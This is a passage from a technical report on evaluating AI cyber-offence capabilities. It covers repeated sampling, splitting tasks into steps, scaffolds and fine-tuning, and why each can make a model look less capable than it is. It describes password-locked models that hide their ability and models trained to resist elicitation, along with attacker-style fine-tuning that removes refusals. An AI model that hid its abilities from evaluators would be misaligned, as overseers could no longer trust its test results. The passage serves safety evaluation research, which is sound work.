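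Current models probably depend less on being given the right tools. In the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues took away either the command-line tool or the Python tool and found no statistically significant effect on success. The models worked around the loss, for instance by running shell commands from inside a Python script. But on InterCode, working around the missing Python tool increased Model E's token use 13-fold and Model F's 120-fold, so a missing tool could still cause failures under a tight token budget. The test was also mild, because both programs remained installed on the machine. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models built or repaired their own tools.

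In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov of Palisade ran two contests in which outside teams competed to get the best performance out of AI agents (*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, 2025). Palisade's own entry, based on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first contest but only 5 of 62 in the second. About two-thirds of the challenges in the second contest required contact with an external machine. Palisade had not designed its scaffold for that, so even thousands of repeated runs would not have helped its agent with the challenges it could not reach. CAI, an agent from a security start-up, solved 20 of the 62.

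The first contest, which had $7,500 in total prize money, also shows how easily a single team can misjudge what agents can do. Petrov and Volkov set the difficulty so that their agent from the earlier InterCode work would solve about half of the challenges. It solved 14 of the 20, and four of the seven agents in the contest solved 19. Among those four, CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their scaffold, another entrant had spent 17, and Palisade had used Claude Code with little more than a suitable prompt.

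Petrov and Volkov propose contests like these as a cheap check on a developer's own elicitation. The standings don't isolate the effect of the scaffold, since the teams may have used different models. Turnout was small. None of the nine security start-ups the organisers invited took part, and CAI's team approached the organisers independently. A contest that attracts few skilled entrants could miss as much as an internal team does, but even this one exposed a gap that more runs of Palisade's older agent might never have revealed.

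People do not always get more out of a model than an evaluator's scaffold does. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of a live contest, found that players often wrote ineffective prompts and left out needed context, which limited the number of challenges solved more than the model's reasoning did. A developer whose risk model concerns unskilled attackers may therefore not need to match the best available scaffold, unless those attackers can download a good one.

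## Splitting a task into steps

In whole-task pass@k, every attempt starts from the beginning. If a run completes four of a task's five steps and fails at the last, the evaluator records a failure and discards the finished steps. An attacker would usually keep them and retry only the fifth.

### Retrying one step at a time

Suppose a task has five steps and a model has a 30% chance of completing each one, independently of the others. A full attempt succeeds only if all five steps do, so its chance of success is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. Over 25 full attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 6%.

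Now suppose the attacker saves progress after each step and tries each step up to five times. The chance of getting through one step is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, and the chance of getting through all five is about 40%. This takes at most 25 step attempts. An attacker who had to start over each time would need about 209 full attempts to reach the same 40%.

In general, if step i succeeds with probability p_i, an attacker who makes r tries at each of n steps succeeds with probability

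(1 − (1 − p_1)^r) × (1 − (1 − p_2)^r) × … × (1 − (1 − p_n)^r)

With a fixed limit of five tries per step, a step that works the first time leaves four tries unused. An attacker who can carry unused tries over to later steps finishes if at least five of the 25 tries succeed, which happens 91% of the time.

| How the attacker works | Maximum step attempts | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| One full attempt | 5 | 0.24% |
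| 25 full attempts | 125 | 6% |
| Up to five tries at each step | 25 | 40% |
| 25 tries, used wherever needed | 25 | 91% |

The gap widens with the number of steps. If each of ten steps works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of 50 full attempts succeeds is 0.03%, while five tries at each step give a 16% chance of completing the task. But the gap is small if one step accounts for most of the difficulty. If four steps work 90% of the time and the fifth works 1% of the time, 25 full attempts give a 15% chance of success, and 25 step attempts with saved progress give a 19% chance.

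All of this assumes that the attacker knows how to divide the task, can save progress and can tell when a step has worked. Attackers who cannot check results lose much of the benefit.

The calculation also applies less directly to agents, because they retry steps within a run. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, a model that fails at one machine can try again without starting over, so the success rate of a full run already includes many retries. Pass@k leaves out progress carried from one run to the next.

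### A million steps without an error

The most extreme demonstration of step-by-step work uses the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading reasoning models had solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks. A model that makes one error per thousand moves has practically no chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle in one pass, and no feasible number of full attempts would change that.

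*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, for each move. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The researchers sampled each move until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. They discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong. The system made every move correctly.

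Voting worked because single moves were easy. If each vote is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree, an answer that wins by k votes is right with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the system accepts about one wrong move in a billion, so it completes the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time. If each call covered several moves, the expected computation would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call, because long sequences rarely match exactly from one sample to the next.

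The system had no verifier to check each move, so an attacker may sometimes not need one. But voting requires the right answer to be more common than any particular wrong one. If steps succeeded only 30% of the time, voting would fail whenever the model gave one particular wrong answer more often than that. Even in this puzzle, errors clustered on certain moves, and one move took 18 rounds to settle.

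The experiment also left out the hardest part of many real tasks, which is coming up with a strategy. Meyerson and colleagues call this insight and distinguish it from execution, carrying the strategy out. They tested only execution, so they supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, they also had models divide the task into steps, with promising results. The main result is good evidence that a weak model can carry out a very long plan, but it gives little evidence about whether an attacker could find such a plan for a dangerous task.

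### When someone else supplies a step

If a model can never do one of the five steps, its whole-task pass@k is zero for every k. But the attacker might do that step personally, or use an existing tool or a second model. If this substitute succeeds on half its tries, and the model has a 30% chance per try on each of the other four steps, an attacker who gets up to five tries at each step will finish the task 46% of the time.

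The ability an agent lacks may be needed for only a small part of the work. *StateAct* (2026) describes an agent that does ordinary computer tasks mainly by typing commands. With commands alone, it earned 45.9% in partial credit, compared with 54.8% for a baseline agent that works from images of the screen. The designers then added a helper agent for the parts that require using the screen. The main agent called on the helper in only 28 of 108 tasks and for 1.1% of its steps. The full system, running on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 26.9% of the tasks, while the best public results were below 21%. The helper does not account for the whole improvement, because the system also had a separate check on finished work and a plan stored outside the model's context.

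In cybersecurity, one model can take over where another stopped. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw a model save time and money by building on a different model's progress against the same target. In Anthropic's Firefox 147 test, the model starts from crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found, so the test measures how well a model can finish a job that another model began. Jones and colleagues (2024) argued that people can misuse a combination of models even when each model is safe on its own.

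Whether such a success counts as the model's depends on what the developer has claimed. "The model cannot complete this task alone" remains true if a person had to do the fifth step. But the inability argument that Goemans and colleagues wrote out is that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Failed runs by the model alone do not establish this, because the claim is about a person using the model.

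A more useful comparison is between what the attacker can achieve with the model and without it, given the same tools and other models. If the attacker can do only the fifth step, the attack succeeds only with the model's help, even though the model's own pass@k is zero. If the second model could have done all five steps, the first adds little. The contributions of the person and the model don't have to add up to 100%, because removing either one may make the attack fail.

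Published scores sometimes combine the model's work with human help. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), Claude Mythos averaged 9.90 out of 16 on ExploitBench with occasional human hints, and reached the top level on 21 of 41 vulnerabilities. Without matching runs that had no hints, readers cannot tell how much of that score is due to the model. Counting hinted successes as the model's own is cautious in an inability argument, but could make comparisons between models unfair.

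### Subtask guidance on Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a direct, though now old, test of what happens when someone else divides the work. The researchers wrote a series of questions for each of the 40 tasks, ending with a request for the flag. The questions for one task cover the file containing the login details, the file with a flaw in its one-time password check, the operator that causes the flaw and the type of value that gets past the check. The researchers compared how often models found the flag with and without these questions.

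With one attempt per task, guidance raised the scores of four models, lowered those of three and left one unchanged. Most of the changes were one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The clearest gain was Llama 3.1 405B's, from three tasks to six.

The researchers then gave the two strongest models three attempts per task, using four scaffolds, and counted a task as solved if any attempt worked. The last column shows how long the first human team took in the original competition, as a measure of difficulty.

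| Model and scaffold | Solved without guidance | Solved with guidance | Hardest task solved with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standard | 17.5% | 17.5% | 52 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commands only | 15.0% | 17.5% | 52 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, interactive terminal | 20.0% | 27.5% | 2 hours 3 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search | 20.0% | 20.0% | 52 minutes |
| GPT-4o, standard | 17.5% | 22.5% | 52 minutes |
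| GPT-4o, commands only | 12.5% | 15.0% | 11 minutes |
| GPT-4o, interactive terminal | 10.0% | 20.0% | 11 minutes |
| GPT-4o, web search | 15.0% | 20.0% | 11 minutes |

Guidance helped in six of the eight comparisons and never hurt. Without it, neither model solved any task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes, even with three attempts. An evaluator who relied on the unguided scores would have underestimated what an attacker with expert help could do with these models.

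Besides dividing the tasks, the guidance included some questions that revealed the answers to earlier ones. In the password task, GPT-4o misidentified the file containing the flaw, but the next question included the correct file name, and the model went on to capture the flag. Models also had 15 actions for a whole task without guidance but five per question with it, so a task with more than three questions allowed more work in total. The gains therefore combine the effects of smaller steps, expert knowledge and longer runs.

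The comparison no longer matters for the strongest models on this benchmark. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 of the 40 tasks, and the model solved all 35 on every attempt without needing the questions. Similar guidance could still help on tasks that current models fail.

### Hard steps and hidden errors

Dividing a task doesn't help if all the difficulty remains in one piece. The hardest Cybench task, Robust CBC, requires several cryptographic insights and took the first human team to solve it almost 25 hours. The guidance told the models which kind of attack to use, but none could carry it out. A model can apparently do many of the steps in a task without being close to finishing it. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of the subtask questions, more than any other model, but captured the flag in only 10% of the tasks with guidance.

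Saving progress can also preserve mistakes. If the attacker's check in the five-step task wrongly accepts one failed attempt in ten, the chance of finishing correctly with up to five tries per step falls from 40% to 21%. That is still higher than with 25 full attempts, but the attacker may discover the mistake only at the end, without knowing which step to repeat.

Errors of this kind are common in long programming tasks. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 projects that would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average, and checked both whether each agent met the new requirements and whether the existing software still worked. In roughly 12% to 30% of cases, the agent broke something that had worked before. Agents passed over 98% of the checks on existing functions on average, so the damage was usually small, but someone who tested only the newest step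 would have missed it.

### Who divides the task

Knowing where to divide a task takes some expertise. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial at RAND with 157 participants, half of whom could use AI chatbots. Access to AI made little statistically detectable difference to whether people completed a whole attack, and almost nobody finished the harder ones. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, so the chatbots seem to have helped them more with starting an attack than with carrying it through.

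*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* describes a live contest in which weaker players often pasted a whole challenge into the model repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. This worked 13% of the time, while novices overall succeeded 27% of the time. It was less useful than ordinary resampling because the players stayed in the same conversation, where earlier mistakes could influence later answers. Stronger players told the model what they suspected and gave it the results that mattered. One player with no experience did unusually well by asking the model about unfamiliar concepts, but said the greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask.

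A plan from someone else can make up for some of this. On the programming projects, Feng and colleagues found that agents gained much more from human plans and guidance than from retrying after seeing their test results. Software can also do part of the job. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold that tracks a task's state, assigns the next piece of work and audits the result. The scaffold improved performance on three benchmarks with different underlying models. A novice could download a scaffold like this without knowing how to design one.

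Agents now do much of the work of splitting tasks into steps. In the live contest, the best autonomous agent would have finished second among the human teams. When Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from the RAND trial to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the supervisor mostly dealt with processes that had stopped responding. The two Astra models also solved Zero Energy without human help, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). These tests all had a clear end point, such as a flag. Where steps are harder to check, an attacker may still need someone who can tell whether a step was done properly.

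## Fine-tuning the model

Fine-tuning produces a different model from the one the evaluator tested. It changes the weights, the learned numbers that determine how probable each next word is, and so replaces the distribution of answers that resampling draws from. An attacker who only splits a task into steps, rewords the prompt, pays for longer runs or adds tools is still using the tested model.

A success rate measured before training does not bound the rate afterwards, because even 10,000 failures in a row limit the rate only for the weights that the evaluator tested. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model normally gives every answer some probability above zero, although the correct ones may be too improbable to observe. Training can raise that probability, and the only way to learn by how much is to train the model and measure again.

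### Who can train a model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals the weights of a closed one can fine-tune the model. An inability argument has to account for this, so Clymer and colleagues require the model to fail the proxy tasks after fine-tuning as well as before.

Customers of a commercial fine-tuning service supply the training data, but the company keeps the weights, so it can restrict the training methods, inspect the data and monitor how customers use the result. A safety case that relies on these limits has to argue that they will hold. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a developer who assumes that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service. People who can only send prompts to a model cannot change its weights. For a closed model with no fine-tuning service, the main worry is that someone will steal the weights.

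### Demonstrations, successes and rewards

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. The attacker collects worked solutions and trains the model to predict them word by word. People can write the solutions, or a stronger model can generate them, which is called distillation. The model doesn't need to have succeeded at the task before.

An attacker without demonstrations can train the model on its own successes. The attacker samples many attempts, uses a verifier to pick out the ones that worked, and trains the model on those, often for several rounds. This may take few successes, since Wei and colleagues used only 33 successful runs in their work on cyber agents.

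Reinforcement learning also starts from the model's own attempts, but it uses the failures too. In a common version called GRPO, the model makes a group of G attempts at each task, and each attempt earns a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then computes an "advantage" for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

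Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If every attempt in the group fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

Pass@G is the chance that a group of G samples contains at least one success. With groups of 16, a task with a 1% success rate gives the model something to learn from in about 15% of groups, a task with a 0.1% rate in 1.6%, and a task with a 0% rate in none. An evaluator who samples a model many times therefore measures a quantity that reinforcement learning depends on.

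Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) compared the last two methods on symbol-rewriting puzzles in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Training on successes improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, while reinforcement learning kept improving it. A successful attempt can include steps that break the puzzle's rules, and training on successes teaches the model those steps too. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same puzzle, so it suppresses steps that are common in failures.

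### An ability that prompting misses

A model can have an ability that ordinary prompts do not reveal. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied this by training models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning, without the password.

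On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others. One example can hardly teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had.

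Locked models fine-tuned on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, performed better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they did with the password. An evaluator who fine-tunes on mediocre demonstrations can therefore still underestimate a model.

Reinforcement learning was less dependable than training on good demonstrations. It recovered most of the coding ability but did worse on mathematics when the model was imitating a very weak one, because the model then produced too few correct answers to reinforce. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning quickly recovered the suppressed abilities.

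A deliberately hidden ability may be easier to recover than one that prompting fails to elicit for other reasons. In a small experiment, unlocking models that had learned the password behaviour from the start of training took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned it later. Greenblatt and colleagues scored a single answer per problem at temperature 0, so they did not measure how many samples would have exposed the hidden ability. But if the model imitated a weak model well, more samples would mostly have shown how the weak model performs.

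### The case for large-k sampling

The best defence of pass@k against fine-tuning comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions of them trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. For mathematics, the base models were Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Other pairs covered programming and questions about images. They gave both models in each pair the same prompts and took up to 1,024 samples per problem.

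With one attempt, the trained models did much better than the base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through a single training run on competition-style mathematics problems:

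| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training more than quadrupled the model's chance of solving a training problem on the first try, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 tries fell slightly. In a separate comparison on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

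A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may sometimes guess the right answer. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of them, at least one answer rested on valid reasoning. The pattern also appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is close to impossible. The trained models' lower variety did not fully explain the pattern, because they still trailed the base models at large k after the researchers raised their temperature to match the base models' randomness.

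*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If the same is true of dangerous tasks, large-k sampling shows in advance which tasks reinforcement learning could make reliable. The untrained model solved 69.1% of the new problems in the table within 256 attempts (pass@256), while the trained model solved 28.3% in one attempt. A developer who had seen no successes in several hundred runs could argue that an attacker would gain little from reinforcement learning.

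This defence does not hold for the number of attempts evaluators usually make. If a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts, its pass@256 is 92% but its pass@10 is only 9.6%, and reinforcement learning might make success nearly certain. *KARL* (2026) gives a real example, an agent trained to answer questions by searching for information. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to test Yue and colleagues' claim, but more than developers now make on most cyber tests.

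### Longer and better-designed training

The main early reply was ProRL (2025). Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time and took steps to keep its attempts varied. They argued that it could then solve problems the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling, especially puzzles on which the base model did poorly.

Wu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ProRL, retested its models using 1,024 to 16,384 samples per question. Much of the apparent gain in ability was a gain in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, for example, the trained model succeeded 96% of the time on one attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, the trained model stayed ahead even at the largest number of samples tested.

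Of all 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model never solved, but it never solved 175 that the base model had solved at least once. Wu and colleagues found that every model they tested lost more questions than it gained, and they describe reinforcement learning as working on an "invisible leash".

For an inability argument, though, the losses hardly matter, because an attacker can keep the original model and use whichever version works. The relevant questions are the 841 that the base model failed on every sample. After training, the model solved 48 of them (5.7%) at least once. For another model, OLMo-2 1B, with only 256 samples per question, the figure was 83 out of 682 (12%). Some of these gains are probably luck, since when success on a question is very rare, one model may solve it by chance while the other doesn't. A single success in thousands of samples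 is also far from reliable. Still, a developer could not assume that a model with no successes on a task would keep failing after fine-tuning.

Stronger evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion comes from training designed for tasks the model always fails. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a type of programming puzzle with its own syntax, so that no model could have seen it before. Qwen3-4B solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward made no progress, as the GRPO formula predicts.

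The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This got training started, but full solutions remained extremely rare. After about 100 steps, they switched back to the pass/fail reward. The model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles for roughly 450 more steps, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. It later solved all the test puzzles.

The researchers' default settings were 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts at each puzzle, so 450 steps come to about 346,000 attempts. An attacker who trains a model this way also samples it far more than most evaluators do, and can build on successes too rare for an evaluator to see.

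Some dangerous tasks also allow partial credit. An attacker could reward a model for reaching milestones like the flags in ExploitBench, although success on small artificial puzzles doesn't show that the method would work on exploits.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect and could see how it arose. They gave a small model puzzles in which it had to reduce a string of symbols to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On the two hardest levels, the untrained model solved no puzzles in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved some within 16. It had learned to combine several simple steps into one valid shortcut. In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B learned similar shortcuts for simplifying logical circuits. At four levels of difficulty, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts, whereas before this training it had rarely solved any in 1,024.

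However, the harder problems in these experiments were hard because the ordinary solution did not fit within the token limit. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B had solved 39 of the 40 circuits whose ordinary solution did fit. An evaluator who raised the limit might have found that the model could already solve many of the others. The experiments therefore show that pass@1,024 under a tight token limit can miss abilities that training makes possible, but they are weaker evidence that an evaluator who also allows long runs would miss them.

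### When reinforcement learning adds something new

Both sides may be right, but under different conditions. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 512 attempts per problem. One had learned the basic skills separately, and after training it could combine them to solve problems it had previously failed even with many attempts. The other had memorised solutions to combined problems without learning the skills well. Reinforcement learning made it more reliable, but the version from before that training matched it within 32 attempts.

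Reinforcement learning may not teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of three to five mathematics problems, using each answer in the next problem. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if the model's earlier training had included two-problem chains, but it didn't help without any such examples, even though the model could solve the individual problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that their model developed shortcuts only if its earlier training had included enough sequences of consecutive simplifying steps.

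If Yue and colleagues' finding holds for dangerous tasks, a developer can rule out gains from reinforcement learning by sampling with a large enough k, but hundreds of samples may not be enough. If the model succeeds 0.1% of the time, an evaluator who makes 256 runs has a 77% chance of seeing no successes, and an attacker's training run could easily include enough attempts to find and reinforce the rare successes.

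If the critics are right, a developer cannot rely on failures on the whole task, however many there are. A model that fails the whole task but can do most of its parts is a particular concern, because reinforcement learning has produced new abilities in such cases. OpenAI's o1-preview showed a similar gap between the parts and the whole task on Cybench. The developer would need to test the component skills separately, or train the model and see whether it improves.

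The evidence so far favours a limited version of Yue and colleagues' claim. Large-k sampling is a fairly good guide to what ordinary pass/fail training will make reliable, but a poor one for training that uses partial credit or teaches a model to combine skills it already has.

### New data from outside

Even if Yue and colleagues are right about reinforcement learning, their argument does not cover an attacker who has new data. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts must start from what the model can produce, whereas demonstrations can contain facts and methods that the model would never have produced itself.

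Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The Qwen model's pass@k was clearly above its base model's at every k, including the large values at which models trained by reinforcement learning had scored lower than the base model.

Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, using the same base model and dataset. On Minerva, reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, scoring 41% against 36% for supervised fine-tuning. With 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning did better, scoring 67% against 55%. Supervised fine-tuning also maintained or increased the number of questions solved on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

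Adding a small number of worked solutions to reinforcement learning can substantially improve a model's results under repeated sampling. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled each model 256 times per problem to find the problems at the edge of its ability. They chose 20 of these, half of which the model had never solved, and trained it on a teacher's worked solutions before applying reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

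In this method, 256 failures on a problem help to identify where a few demonstrations would be most useful, and the model may still be able to learn to solve it. An attacker could do the same with solutions from an expert, a leaked document or a stronger model, though solutions to the most dangerous tasks may be hard to get. For an open-weight model, new sources may appear years after the developer's tests. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers show a margin of safety, for instance by showing that the model also fails easier versions of a task.

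### Testing the worst case

Before releasing a model, a developer can also fine-tune it as an attacker would and measure the result. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good data, strong tools for reinforcement learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

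The researchers trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to make it as capable as possible in biology, where it could browse the web, and in cybersecurity, where it worked in a command-line environment. Finally, they compared its performance with that of other open-weight models and o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models.

They concluded that the fine-tuned model remained below o3 overall, and OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High", the level below Critical in its safety framework. They thought the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but would not advance them substantially. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High in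 either field.

OpenAI's fine-tuning result is much better evidence about a well-equipped attacker than a pass@k score for the released model, because few attackers can train a model as well as OpenAI can. It is still not a strict upper bound on what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, and Clymer and colleagues regard its failure to bring out an ability as weaker evidence that the model lacks that ability than the failure of supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations. An attacker might also have data that OpenAI lacked.

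The conclusion applies only to gpt-oss, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

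## What each kind of effort gains for the same compute

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Wei and colleagues asked what an attacker could do with less than $36, and compared five ways of spending it on the same model and tasks. Their study is the most direct test of whether plain resampling captures an attacker's options, but the detailed results support their conclusion less firmly than the headline result does.

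### Five ways to spend eight GPU hours

The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from 2024. The tasks came from InterCode, the high-school-level set that Turtayev and colleagues also used. Wei and colleagues discarded 10 broken tasks, kept 54 for development and used 36 of similar difficulty as the test set. Each run had 20 rounds, and in each round the model issued a command and read the result. A single run solved 58% of the test tasks on average.

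The attacker in this experiment had 8 hours on an H100 GPU and no help from experts, worked solutions or stronger models. Every improvement had to come from the model itself and from the flags, which showed whether an attempt had worked.

| Kind of effort | What the attacker does | What the budget allows |
|---|---|---|
| More samples | Repeats the same run | Up to 33 samples |
| More rounds | Lets each run continue for longer | Single-run success levelled off at 40 rounds, after 2.5 hours |
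| Prompt refinement | Adds advice based on the last failure | At most 15 attempts |
| Self-training | Fine-tunes the model on its own successes | 7.1 hours for training and testing, leaving at most 3 samples |
| Workflow refinement | Has the model rewrite its scaffold | About 2 hours per rewrite, leaving at most 3 samples |

For prompt refinement, the same model read the transcript of a failed run and wrote a short note naming one thing to stop doing and up to three to try. The next run's prompt included the note. For workflow refinement, the model rewrote the code that controls each round, and the researchers tested the new version on the development tasks. The model then received the score and wrote another version.

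Prompt refinement gave the best result, raising the share of tasks solved from 58% to over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Wei and colleagues conclude that pass@k scores based on resampling understate the threat, because even a basic change to the prompt can do better. They advise evaluators to increase at least the number of attempts and the number of rounds until results level off, and to show that they have.

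### How much resampling achieved alone

In the paper's results, prompt refinement left an average of 6.70 of the 36 tasks unsolved after ten tries, only slightly fewer than the 6.99 left by plain resampling. Both methods start with the same unrefined run, yet that first run left 16.20 tasks unsolved in one set of results and 15.08 in the other. Since chance produced a difference of 1.12 tasks there, it could easily account for the final gap of 0.29.

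Ten tries of each kind also don't use the same amount of compute. If 8 hours is enough for 33 plain samples or 15 refined ones, ten refined tries use about as much compute as 22 plain ones. The number of tasks that resampling left unsolved was still falling by about 0.3 with each extra try, so eleven plain samples would probably have matched ten refined tries. Wei and colleagues also rank refinement first at equal compute, but these counts give that ranking little support.

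Resampling alone raised the share of tasks solved from 58% to 81% in ten tries, so an evaluator who reported pass@10 would have found nearly all of the 40% gain. The experiment gives strong reason not to rely on a single run, but it is only weak evidence that pass@10 would have misled anyone about this model on these tasks.

The five-method comparison on InterCode also gives little evidence about the tasks that matter in an inability argument. With the same settings, an average run solved only 2.6 of the 40 Cybench tasks and 6.5 of 200 tasks from a New York University contest, and the researchers did not compare all five methods on those harder sets. On InterCode, the model already solved most tasks in one run, so there were plenty of rare successes for resampling to find. Resampling and self-training also both depend on a perfect verifier, which the flag provides.

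The small budget probably favoured methods that need no preparation. Self-training used almost all of the 8 hours, but an attacker needs to do it only once and can then use the trained model on any number of similar targets. Wei and colleagues separate this "adaptation-time" compute from compute used during an attack, and preparation matters more where a failed attempt cannot be undone. With more compute or more targets, the five methods could rank differently.

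### The cost of too much self-training

The self-training experiment used 33 successful runs from the development tasks. Wei and colleagues report that after five passes through this data, the model did better than the original on the test tasks at different values of k. After ten passes, its pass@1 on the development tasks was higher, but its pass@k at larger k had fallen on both the development and test tasks.

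The likely reason is that the model's attempts became less varied. It got stuck repeating one command on 0.9 test tasks per run before training and on 1.8 after ten passes. An attacker planning one attempt might accept this for a higher pass@1, but one planning thirty would do better to stop training earlier.

Training did not reduce the number of test tasks the model failed in a single run, which again complicates the result. The model failed 16.2 tasks per run before training, 16.8 after five passes and 16.6 after ten. Rewriting the scaffold reduced the count to 13.2, so it is the better supported of the two ways to prepare an agent in advance.

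### Why refined attempts need a different estimator

Chen and colleagues' estimator picks k of the n runs at random, which makes sense only if the runs are interchangeable. Refined attempts are not, because each prompt depends on the failures before it. If a chain of refined attempts fails eleven times and succeeds on the twelfth, the estimator gives a pass@6 of 50%, even though the first six attempts all failed and the twelfth may have needed the earlier failures to succeed.

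Let p_j be the chance that attempt j succeeds once all the earlier ones have failed. The chance of success within k attempts is then

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_k)

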